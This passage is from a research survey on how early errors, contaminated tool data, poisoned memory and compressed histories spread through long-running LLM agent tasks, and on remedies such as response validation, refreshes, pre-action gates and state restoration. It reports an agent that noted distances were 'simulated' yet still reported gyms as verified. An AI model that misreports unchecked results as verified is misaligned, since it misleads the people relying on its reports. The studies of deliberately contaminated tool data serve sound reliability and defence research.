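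When Jin and colleagues could trace a chain error to a single file, earlier omissions outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one. In one chain, the official fix changed five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. A later test failed even though the agent made the right change for the later bug. It is hard to blame the agent for some of these omissions, because later tests occasionally require things that the earlier bug reports never mentioned.

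Keeping the conversation hardly helped, because remembering an omission does not add the missing code to the file. GPT-5.5 was the exception, rising from 42.2% to 46.8%. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark of successive package upgrades, also found that agents struggled to build on their own changes. Nine agent configurations resolved an average of 44.8% of its tasks, but that rate alone does not show how much of the difficulty came from inherited code.

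### Memory carried between turns

Many agents save notes about a user or a task and read them back later. A wrong tool response could enter these notes and influence the agent after the tool has returned to normal. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this effect from the effect of the data the agent receives in the current turn. They replayed 23-turn financial advice dialogues with 10 users, using seven models. At every turn, the agent looked up market data and news, recommended three to five stocks and updated a memory with four fields: the user's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and latest recommendations.

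Each dialogue ran once with clean tool data and once with contaminated data. The contamination was deliberately extreme. It reversed the risk scores, so that a speculative stock with a score of 5 appeared to have a score of 1, and adjusted other figures and headlines to match. Wu and colleagues measured the difference between two lists of recommendations as

drift = 0.7 × difference in order + 0.3 × (1 − shared stocks / all stocks in either list).

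With contaminated data, at least one recommended stock was too risky for the user in 65% to 93% of turns, depending on the model, compared with 46% to 78% in clean sessions. In 69 of the 70 contaminated dialogues, this happened in the first turn, before memory could have any effect. Across 1,563 contaminated turns, no agent explicitly questioned whether the tool data were reliable.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they ran further sessions in which only the current data or only the memory was contaminated:

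| What was contaminated | Drift | Turns with an unsuitable stock |
|---|---|---|
| Current data and memory | 0.384 | 92.6% |
| Current data only | 0.314 | 94.8% |
| Memory only | 0.186 | (not given) |

Contaminated current data alone were enough to produce the unsuitable recommendations. Wu and colleagues conclude that drift involves both current data and memory, since memory alone produced 49% of the full drift. However, two clean sessions with the same hosted model also differed by 0.174 to 0.230, depending on the model. The drift from memory alone falls within that range, so it may only be baseline divergence.

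Wu and colleagues also compared turns in which the clean and contaminated memories happened to be identical. They call this comparison diagnostic, not causal, because such turns may not be typical.

These results don't show that agent memory is generally safe. The data stayed contaminated at every turn, so memory could add little, and three of the four fields accepted only entries from fixed lists. An agent that writes free text could save "saline often runs low" after one wrong reading and then order too early for weeks. *Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the work with eight models, reports that contaminating only the current turn still produced 95% of the violations. Asking the agent to verify its own answer failed because the check used the same manipulated data. For one leading model, a comparison with its own knowledge detected the manipulation in at least 99% of turns but didn't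 make the recommendations more suitable.

*DriftGuard* (2026) applies the distinction between path and outcome divergence to memory by comparing pairs of runs that differ only in what the agent remembers. One score measures changes in tool choice, arguments and call structure, and another measures later effects on security and the task.

### Compressed histories

A summary of the agent's history is another kind of memory, and it replaces the original tool responses. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied this replacement in AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps mentioned earlier. They took 590 points at which an agent's history had been compressed and continued from each with the uncompressed recent history and with the new summary. There were 4,640 continuations of up to five actions. (They rebuilt each state by repeating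 the recorded steps, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that they did not measure whether it matched the original.)

With the summary, the environment rejected about 11 more actions per 100 at the first step after compression. Agents also repeated more of their earlier calls, especially from the second step onward. They had apparently lost track of what they had done and had to find out again.

In a separate test, Min and colleagues sampled the agent's next action 24 times from each of several versions of the history. They compared the resulting choices with those from the full history, on a scale where 0 means the same probabilities and 1 means no overlap:

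| Treatment of the most recent messages | Difference from full history |
|---|---|
| Kept word for word | 0.149 |
| Compressed into the summary | 0.233 |
| Left out | 0.289 |

By this measure, the summary preserved about 40% of the benefit of keeping the recent messages. Compression could therefore weaken the influence of a wrong stock reading, but also that of the later reading that corrects it.

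Agents also had trouble recognising that they had finished. When a run should have ended, they stopped in 66.6% of samples if they had the full history, but in only 44.6% if they had a summary limited to about 2,000 tokens. If the supply agent continued after its last step, it could send the report twice or place a second order.

These effects lowered success on complete tasks. With a standard summary prompt and a limit of about 4,000 tokens, MiniMax-M3 succeeded in 71.4% of runs, compared with 85.7% without compression. The share of tasks it solved in both of two runs fell from 77.4% to 59.5%. Min and colleagues then compared summaries that led to more or fewer rejected and repeated actions, and had a model use the comparison to rewrite the summary instructions. The new instructions raised success to 77.1%. With Kimi-K2.7-Code, they raised it from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7%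 without compression. Much of the loss therefore came from how the summaries were written, which an operator can change without changing the model.

Many deployed agents have much higher limits and compress less often. But Jin and colleagues used agents that summarised only above 50,000 tokens, and inherited repositories also reduced these agents' performance more with summaries (a relative drop of 40%) than with the full history (33%).

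The average can hide a few serious cases. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that compression usually caused a little extra work but did severe damage at a few points. Min and colleagues counted only rejected and repeated actions, so a summary that changed 52 units to 48 would have passed their test if it caused neither.

### What an operator can undo

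Whether a change is reversible depends on where it ended up:

| Where the wrong value or its effect is | How to reverse it | Cost | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool response in the history | Repeat the query | One call, if the tool now works | The old value beside the new one |
| A summary | Repeat the query and correct the summary | A few calls | Other details that the summary lost |
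| Saved memory | Correct the entry and anything derived from it | A search through later entries | Advice already given |
| A file | Restore the earlier version | Later work that depended on the file | Copies in other systems |
| An order | Cancel it | A fee, or the full price after dispatch | Decisions based on the smaller budget |
| A sent report | Send a correction | The readers' time | Actions the readers have already taken |

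The first two are easy only if the true value is still available. Agents in AppWorld could query the apps again after compression, but a brief sensor reading or the earlier version of a web page may exist only in the original response. Operators can guard against this by keeping the full tool responses outside the prompt, which uses storage but no model time.

Changes to files, orders and reports are harder to undo when more later steps relied on them. If a coding agent made a bad first fix and then two good ones on top of it, restoring the original repository also removes the good fixes. Similarly, if the mistaken saline order had used so much of the budget that the agent postponed an order for gloves, cancelling the saline would return the money, but the hospital would still have no gloves on order until the agent or a member of staff revisited the decision to postpone them.

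## What early errors do in long tasks

An early error can persist through the rest of a run in an order the agent placed or a file it edited. A language model also rereads its earlier mistakes at every later step, which may make it more likely to make new ones. Several studies report that errors in long runs come in clusters or start early, but only some can show that one error caused the next.

### Filling a history with errors

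The clearest evidence comes from a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Each model received a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and answered with the new total. The task required no planning, and the dictionary stayed in the prompt throughout.

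A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Suppose the first three words stand for 20, −5 and 8, so the correct totals are 20, 15 and 23. If a model answers 20, 16 and 24, only its second turn counts as an error. Its third total is also wrong, but that turn counts as correct because the model added 8 to its previous total.

All but the two smallest of the seven models were almost always right at the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy at individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

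The fall in accuracy could come from the growing length of the history or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories were equally long, so length could not explain any difference in accuracy between them.

Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start because of the task's length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which is the self-conditioning mentioned earlier. The paper graphs the accuracies at turn 100 without listing the values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

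The experiment differs from a changed tool response in two ways. First, the errors were in the model's own answers, while the dictionary, which served as the tool, stayed correct. An agent that correctly copies a wrong stock figure from a tool may have no apparent mistake in its history. Second, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of errors over the whole history. A 10% share means about ten wrong answers before turn 100, whereas a single wrong answer is about 1%. The results are therefore good evidence that a history with many errors does harm, but weaker evidence about the effect of one error.

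### Model size and reasoning

Larger models handled long tasks better than smaller ones, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues tested three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B). All three were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. One possible explanation is that models learn to continue whatever pattern is in the prompt. This ability, which is stronger in larger models, helps them follow good examples but also leads them to continue a pattern of wrong answers.

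Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all were. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The training rewards correct results, which may weaken the models' tendency to continue a pattern. The models' earlier reasoning was also absent from the history, so they may have treated each turn more independently. If the second reason is the main one, an agent that keeps its earlier reasoning in its history may not get the same protection.

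Other ways of making models think worked less well. When Sinha and colleagues prompted ordinary models to work step by step, accuracy still fell as errors increased. They also told models to check the previous total before each update. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text used up the space in their prompts. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

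No one seems to have independently replicated the experiment yet. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) uses the same range of Qwen3 models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but inserts blocks of text instead of errors. At every step, the model wrote down a counter and read it back. The blocks disturbed this counter far more than they disturbed the model's work on individual items. This suggests that values a model carries forward are fragile, but the paper does not test whether errors lead to more errors.

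Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in the failures of real agents by searching existing annotations for descriptions of agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These percentages are only a rough guide, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when it keeps meeting the same obstacle.

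### Clusters of errors in agent runs

Rahman and colleagues provide the most detailed record of how errors follow each other in realistic work. Their data include human labels for every step of 565 software repair runs and 1,851 computer-use runs, in which agents worked in a terminal.

| Chance that a step is wrong | Software repair | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| After a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
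| After a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

In the two-state model described earlier, each error led to about 0.6 further wrong steps with the software figures, and would lead to about 1.1 with the computer-use figures.

Another of their results suggests that errors have longer-lasting effects. A judge model classified each error as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. New errors made up 58% of all errors in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. Some fall is unavoidable, because the first error in a run cannot be a consequence of another. But the two-state model would predict a smaller fall, from 53% to 47%, for a 30-step computer-use run. Either errors have consequences for longer than that model assumes, or the judge model was more likely to attribute errors to earlier ones when there were more earlier errors. Both explanations remain possible, because two judge models agreed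 only moderately on this classification (0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

How steps were labelled affects how to interpret the clusters. Annotators marked a step as wrong if it was a decision that took the agent away from any route to a solution. If an agent adopts a hopeless plan and follows it for five steps, all five may therefore be marked wrong even though the agent made only one bad decision.

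Annotators also judged each step by the information the agent had at the time. If the supply agent orders saline because of a false reading of 48, the order counts as a correct step. The labels record only the agent's own mistakes, so an operator can't use them to estimate the damage from a wrong tool response.

Whether agents recovered from their first mistake depended heavily on feedback from the environment. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed errors the agents had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. Over all runs with a mistake, 30.5% succeeded. About 43% of failed runs had no single decisive error.

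### Successes and failures on the same task

Hard tasks produce more errors at every step, so comparing successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task is fairer. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, did this with records from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. The tasks involve everyday and professional software, such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. The three runs included both a success and a failure in 515 combinations of model and task (22.5%), of which Lee could analyse 488.

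For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. The score of a run is

tools in both the run and the list / tools in either.

Successful runs scored on average 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). This is a modest difference, and in about 40% of combinations the successful runs did not score higher. The gap also appeared late:

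| Share of the run completed | Successful runs score higher by |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

The first three differences are small enough to be due to chance. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, compared with a usual rate of 18.1%. Lee concludes that agents fail by drifting gradually from the shared path rather than because of one early mistake.

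Lee's own example is at least as consistent with a wrong turn. GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone for a software project, and its successful run took six steps. A failed run began with the same five steps, but at step 6 the agent called a different tool for fetching web pages. It then made 32 more calls outside the list and never wrote the required file.

The low score may also be a result of the failure rather than its cause, because a failing agent may never reach the last tools on the list, such as the one that writes the file. The jump in the last quarter of the run would fit this explanation. Like tool sequence similarity, the score uses only the names of tools, so it can't detect a wrong figure that an agent will later put in its report. Something may therefore have gone wrong in the first half of a run even if there is no gap in the scores by then.

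Lee acknowledges that something else about a run could affect both the path and the result. For example, a web page that fails to load might lead an agent to use an unusual tool and also leave it without the information it needs. Lee proposes a direct test but has not carried it out. It would split runs after 75% of their length and steer one branch back towards the shared path.

### When errors enter and when they become visible

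Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of systems with several cooperating agents. A language model read each run in full and marked the earliest error that contributed to the failure. It also marked when the failure became visible and any evidence before that point that contradicted the error.

In the 88 runs from the larger of their two sources, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 1,794 runs of coding agents. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

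Part of the early timing comes from looking for the earliest error in each run. If three harmful errors fall at random points in a run, the median position of the first is 21% of the way through. Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded a second, independent error that contributed to the failure in only 34 of the 95 runs, so looking for the earliest error can't explain all of the early timing.

In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of these runs. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

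The finding that contrary evidence is often available is useful, but the rate at which agents used it is low partly because the sample leaves out any runs in which using it led to success.

The annotations also warrant caution. Wang, Wen and colleagues do not report checking their own protocol against human annotators, although their starting points fell within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the 88 runs. In 55% of the runs from one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the controlling agent and the surrounding program produced the final answer. The early error may not have decided the outcome in those runs.

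In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on HORIZON, a benchmark that makes tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. As tasks got longer, success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply.

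If errors were independent, the success rate would drop most with the first subtask and less with each one after it (for example, 80% success with one subtask, 64% with two and 51% with three). The sharp drop in HORIZON doesn't fit this pattern, which suggests that something changes in longer tasks. But longer tasks have longer histories, more instructions and sometimes harder steps, so the curve doesn't show that earlier errors cause the drop.

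A judge model also assigned the failures to seven categories:

- changes in the environment that the agent missed;
- misunderstood or unclear instructions;
- false assumptions;
- planning errors;
- forgetting an instruction that was still in the prompt;
- losing information that no longer fitted in the prompt;
- "history error accumulation", where the effects of an early mistake build up.

In an example of the last category, an agent forgets to exclude deleted records from a database table, and every later calculation that uses the table comes out too high. A wrong tool response could cause the same errors. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that planning and memory problems became dominant as tasks grew longer.

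The judge agreed closely with a human annotator on 40 failures (0.84), although two human experts agreed less with each other (0.61). Agreement shows that readers describe a failure in similar terms, but not that the run would have succeeded without the early mistake.

### Do errors cause further errors?

Errors can cluster without causing each other. In the earlier example of 90 easy runs and 10 hard ones, no error caused another, yet the rates were almost the same as in the software repair data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises the same concern about programs that predict failures while an agent is running. A program evaluated on many tasks at once may score well by recognising hard tasks instead of runs that have gone wrong. The study therefore compares repeated attempts by the same model at the same task.

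An operator who has step labels can check whether errors cluster within a run. If a run has 30 steps and six are wrong, and the errors fall in random order, the step after a wrong one would be wrong about 17% of the time, because five of the other 29 steps are wrong. A measured rate of 40% would mean that errors cluster more than the run's overall error rate explains. But this wouldn't show that earlier errors caused later ones, because all six might come from a stretch in which the agent had to use a badly documented tool.

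The table shows which alternative explanations each comparison leaves open:

| Comparison | Harder tasks | Other differences between runs | A harder stretch within the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from many runs together (Rahman and colleagues) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Successes and failures of one model on one task (Lee) | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Consecutive calls within one run (Lee) | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
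| Errors placed in the history (Sinha and colleagues) | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Paired continuation | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

More careful labelling would not close these gaps, because annotators can record what happened after an error but not what would have happened without it. In the last two designs, the tester decides where the error goes and keeps everything else the same, so the two outcomes can be compared. The experiment on chains of software bugs in the previous section also allows this comparison.

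There is good evidence that a model's own errors can cause more errors, but it comes from an artificial task and models that answered without reasoning. The evidence on inherited files is also good, and it comes from realistic work. Neither experiment shows whether a wrong tool response makes an agent's later decisions worse beyond the effect of the wrong value itself.

A paired continuation with a third arm could test whether correcting a wrong figure undoes its effect. The supply agent receives the original stock figure in the first arm, a wrong figure in the second, and a wrong figure followed by the correct one in the third, before the agent has changed anything. If the agent still made more errors in the third arm than in the first, the correction would not have fully undone the harm.

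### Is an early change worse than a late one?

An early error in a long task can affect more steps than a later one, but the agent also has more chances to correct it, so early errors aren't always more harmful. Which effect matters more depends on how likely the agent is to correct the error and on when it takes an action that it can't undo.

The 12-step supply round can illustrate both effects. Suppose a wrong value enters at step 2 or at step 10 and could affect every later step until the agent corrects it. Suppose also that the agent has either no chance or a 20% chance of correcting it at each later step:

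| | Error at step 2 | Error at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps affected, no correction | 10 | 2 |
| Later steps affected on average, 20% chance of correction per step | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Chance that the error remains at the end, 20% chance of correction per step | 11% | 64% |

If the agent never corrects the error, an early error affects five times as many steps as a late one. If the agent has some chance of correcting it, the early error still affects more steps, but the late one is about six times as likely to remain at the end. The late error is then the bigger concern for an operator who cares only about the final report. If every affected step costs money, the early error is worse.

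When an action is irreversible, the agent has to catch any error before taking it. After a false saline reading at step 2, the supply agent places its order at step 4, so it can notice the error only at step 3. If it has a 20% chance of correcting the error there, it places the wrong order 80% of the time, however many steps follow. The number of chances to check before the next mutating step therefore predicts the risk better than the error's position in the run.

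Published evidence on whether early departures from the shared path do more harm than later ones is limited. Lee found practically no relationship between when a run departed and whether it succeeded (a correlation of −0.02, where 0 means none). However, the runs that departed early had already used a different mix of tools before that point, so the runs differed in more than timing. Lee also found that successes and failures differed more on shorter tasks, and suggests that agents have less opportunity to get back on course in those tasks.

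The finding that most failures start early doesn't show that early errors do more harm than late ones, because early errors may just be more common. Suppose 60 runs contain an early error and 30 of them fail, while 20 runs contain a late error and 10 of them fail. Three-quarters of the failures then start early, but half the runs in each group fail. To compare the harm, researchers would also need to count the early errors that agents recovered from, which a study of failed runs leaves out.

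Other results suggest that an early error is likely to be worse when nothing later prompts the agent to fix it. In the chains of software bugs, agents rarely fixed the third bug if an earlier fix had failed, so a failure on the first bug put two later ones at risk. Nothing in the procedure prompted the agents to repair the earlier fix. In the data from Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, software agents had a high success rate after a mistake because tests later in the run gave them a reason to go back.

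None of the experiments discussed here places the same error at different steps of the same task. Such a test is hard to design because a run's second tool response usually contains different information from its tenth, so moving the error also changes what the error is about. The supply round could avoid this problem because the agent looks up eight items that don't depend on each other. A tester could tell it to look up saline first in some runs and last in others, and return 48 instead of 52 in both cases. Each order of lookups would need its own unaltered runs for comparison.

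## Limiting the spread of a change

An operator can intervene when a response arrives, while the agent is still gathering information, just before a mutating step, or after the damage is done. The measures act on different carriers of the change and fail in different ways:

| Measure | Carrier it acts on | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the response | Text | Rules for every tool | A wrong value that breaks no rule gets through |
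| Query again | Text and path | Extra calls and text | The new text derails a run that was going well |
| Check before a mutating step | State | Delays and blocked valid actions | The agent wrongly does nothing, so no check runs |
| Return to an earlier state | State and text | Repeated work | The restoration is incomplete |

### Validating a response

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that checks each tool response against rules learned from fault-free runs. The rules cover regularities such as which fields always appear, which numbers are always positive, and which values must match the agent's request. If a response breaks a rule, the program adds a notice that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. The original response stays in place, and the agent may ignore the notice.

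The main test used 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks, in each of which a tool returned wrong data. Across four models, the notices raised the number of completed runs from 35 of 320 (10.9%) to 90 of 320 (28.1%). With the notices, 62 runs that had previously failed were completed, while seven that had previously succeeded failed.

The benefit of the notices depended on whether the fault would otherwise have stopped the agent. In τ-bench's retail tasks, notices raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's successes from 6 to 20 in 50 runs when an order had an impossible status. When the amounts in an order didn't add up, it succeeded in 35 of 50 runs with or without notices, because nine runs succeeded only with notices and nine only without them. In 32 AppWorld tasks, the program flagged every fault, but the agent completed 25 tasks with or without notices.

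Most of the benefit seems to have come from the list of other tools. In a separate test on 57 tasks with two models, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general warning to every response. The success rate rose by 12.3 percentage points when the warning included the list and by 0.9 points when it didn't. The supply agent has no second stock tool, so it would probably benefit less.

Validation also misses many realistic faults. In another test, someone who had not seen the rules designed faults based on published production incidents. The program flagged about 46% of them, and task completion did not change. It caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text.

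The notices added 7% to model charges, whereas a second model that reviewed every call added 498%. False alarms are a bigger concern. Agents received them in 14 of 114 fault-free runs. The success rate on fault-free runs was unchanged, with five runs succeeding only with the notices and five only without them, but the interval allows for a loss of up to 5.3 points. If that loss were real, and the gain on faulty runs were at the low end of its interval (11.3 points), the notices would help overall only if at least 32% of runs contained a fault.

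### Querying again after an outdated response

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, used paired continuations to test whether a fresh query helps. Qwen3-14B performed household tasks in ALFWorld, always choosing its top-scoring token. The researchers ran each task unaltered, then ran it again and, a quarter of the way through, replaced the environment's current response with the one from two actions earlier. The replacement did not change the simulated house.

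Xiao and colleagues continued the run twice from the same state after zero, one, two or four more actions. In one continuation, the agent carried on. In the other, the program added a "look" action and showed the agent its current surroundings, a step they call a refresh.

A single outdated response did considerable damage. These are the success rates on 75 tasks without a refresh:

| Response a quarter of the way through | Success |
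|---|---|
| Correct | 81.3% |
| Replaced by a message that it was unavailable | 72.0% |
| One action old | 68.0% |
| Two actions old | 60.0% |

The response from two actions earlier lowered success by 21.3 points, more than twice as much as the message that no response was available.

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of a refresh on 93 other tasks that the agent had completed in the unaltered run. With the outdated response and no refresh, the agent failed 30 of them. With a refresh one action later, it completed 15 of those 30 but failed 4 of the 63 it had completed without the refresh. When the response was correct, the same refresh caused the agent to fail 6 of the 93 tasks.

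An immediate refresh produced a net gain of seven successes after an outdated response and a net loss of six after a correct one. The difference between the two effects was 14.0 points with no delay, 18.3 after one action, 15.1 after two and 14.0 after four. These figures are too uncertain to show that one delay was better than another.

The results were weaker when the researchers included tasks that the agent had failed in the unaltered run. Over all 106 tasks, refreshing after an outdated response rescued 17 runs and ruined 10. Refreshing after a correct response rescued 2 and ruined 6. On a separate set of 100 tasks, refreshing after an outdated response raised the success rate by only 4 points.

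### Why an average gain can hide ruined runs

The average effect of a remedy is the share of runs it rescues minus the share it ruins. In the 106 tasks, the remedy rescued 17 runs and ruined 10, a net gain of seven runs, or 6.6 percentage points. A remedy that rescued seven runs and ruined none would have the same average effect. An operator could apply the second remedy everywhere, but would need to choose carefully when to use one that ruins 10 of 106 runs.

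An accurate update can make a run fail because it adds text to the history, which may change the path of a run close to a decision threshold. Xiao and colleagues tested this by performing the refresh but hiding the result from the agent. On 67 tasks, with the refresh performed four actions after the outdated response, success rose by 13.4 points when the agent saw the result and by 10.4 when it didn't. Eight of the ten failing runs that the full refresh fixed also succeeded when the result was hidden. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the new information, perhaps because the agent had already received several correct responses by then.

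Some of the rescued and ruined runs may also reflect the agent's sensitivity to any added text. Suppose a remedy has no effect and the agent succeeds in 60% of continuations from some state. If the tester compares one continuation with the remedy and one without, 24% of pairs will look like rescues and 24% like ruined runs.

### Refreshing selectively

Xiao and colleagues then trained a rule to decide when to refresh. It uses signs such as repeated actions and lack of progress to estimate the chance that the agent received a wrong response, the chance of success without a refresh (p₀) and the chance with one (p₁). It then calculates

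score = (1 − p₀) p₁ − 2 p₀ (1 − p₁).

The first part is high when a refresh is likely to rescue the run, and the second is high when a refresh is likely to ruin it. The factor of 2 gives extra weight to ruined runs. If p₀ is 0.4 and p₁ is 0.7, the score is 0.18, which favours a refresh. If p₀ is 0.7 and p₁ is 0.8, the score is −0.04, so the rule doesn't refresh, even though the estimated chance of success would rise by 10 percentage points. To refresh, the rule also requires an estimated chance of at least 87.6% that the response was wrong.

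The researchers tested the rule on the 75 tasks in the table above, with all four kinds of response. Success over the 300 runs rose from 70.33% to 73.33% (95% interval for the gain 0.67 to 5.67 points). Eleven runs that had failed without the rule succeeded with it, and two that had succeeded failed. Most of the gain came from responses two actions old, where success rose from 60.0% to 69.3%. The rule never refreshed after a correct response.

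A simpler rule that refreshed whenever a response looked wrong gained 2.0 points, rescuing six runs and ruining none. The difference between the two rules could be due to chance. Three-quarters of the test runs contained a planted fault. If only 1 in 100 runs received a response two actions old, the selective rule would add about one success per 1,000 runs.

### Retrying, switching or stopping

When repeating a call doesn't work, an agent has to switch to another tool or stop. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, added faults to existing customer-service and function-calling benchmarks. Each call had a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five random faults per run. In some runs they also blocked a tool throughout, forcing the agent to switch. During training they sometimes blocked every route, which made stopping the right choice, but they did not score this in the tests.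 Success fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points.

One remedy is to add notes to the agent's prompt that list how often earlier runs recovered from each type of error, which tools can replace each other, and rules such as retrying once before switching tools. On 402 retail tasks with faults, the notes raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 20.1% to 36.9%. Additional training on faulty tools raised the rate to 26.4% without the notes and 40.8% with them.

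The benefit of the notes varied with the type of fault:

| Fault | Success without notes | Success with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed response | 11.5% | 36.8% |
| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% |
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% |
| Missing data, no error message | 20.6% | 29.1% |
| Outdated value | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Wrong value | 33.8% | 29.2% |

The notes helped most with explicit errors and not at all with wrong values, so they would do little against a false stock reading. In a separate comparison, the substitute tools and rules alone raised success by 10.5 points, while the recovery statistics alone raised it by 1.7. As in the work by Panthi and Abdelfattah, agents benefited mainly from knowing what else they could do.

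The notes increased token use by 57% in runs with faults and by 17% in runs without. The 36.9% figure also depends on updating the recovery statistics after every run with the benchmark's result for whether the agent succeeded. An operator may not have that information.

A supplier may accept an order just before the connection times out, and repeating the call would then order the saline twice. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a call that returns an explicit error had no effect and is always safe to repeat. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead adds a program that checks whether the action has already taken effect before the agent repeats it. The supply agent could check its open orders before it retries.

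### Checking before a mutating step

A check before a mutating step can stop a wrong value from changing the environment, even if the value stays in the agent's history. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses "gates", small programs that read the current database and compare the planned action with a written rule, such as the conditions for cancelling a booking. A gate then allows the action or rejects it with a reason. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, gates prevented some failures in which agents had silently left the database in a wrong state. The improvement also appeared on a separate set of tasks.

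Gates work only for rules that someone has written down. For other cases, BlackSwan, the system in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), holds back a mutating action, works out which observable facts would show that the action is wrong, and checks for them. For a saline order, those facts could include a stock of 50 units or more, or an order that is already open. SABER's safeguard instead prompts the user to confirm the action.

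Checks can block valid actions. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested automatic checks on 9,930 shell commands (text instructions to an operating system). The checks caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of valid ones. At those rates, if 1% of an agent's commands were invalid, 1,000 commands would produce about 10 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Checking only the syntax and program names caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. These detection rates don't show how many more tasks an agent would complete with the checks.

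A check that uses a model has an adjustable threshold. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), a model estimates the probability that an action shouldn't run now, and the program blocks the action if that probability is above the threshold. A lower threshold blocks more wrong actions but also more correct ones. An operator can set it lower for an expensive order than for a small edit to a file.

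### Returning to an earlier state

If the agent has already changed the environment, it can try to restore an earlier state. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lost in Recovery*, using agents that operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. They started with successful runs whose recorded actions also succeeded in three replays. At a chosen step, they had the agent do something that made the task fail, then gave it a few steps to return to the earlier state. They judged the restoration by comparing the screens and by replaying the remaining actions from the original run to see whether the task still succeeded.

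Agents rarely returned to an earlier state without instructions to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the earlier state in 27.0% of cases when it had two steps, and in 6.4% when it had ten. Agents can also correct a mistake by moving forward, so the other runs did not necessarily fail. With explicit instructions, restoration rates were on average 17.9 percentage points higher.

Bang and colleagues then tested restoration on complete tasks. One model looked for errors after every step, and the agent tried to return to an earlier state when it found one. The success rates are averages of two runs:

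| Agent | Without restoration | With restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |

Two runs are too few to establish differences this small. In a separate test with three runs, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 39.4% to 44.3% with the best of four versions of the method. EvoCUA-32B was the worst at restoring earlier states, and more attempts often took it further off course.

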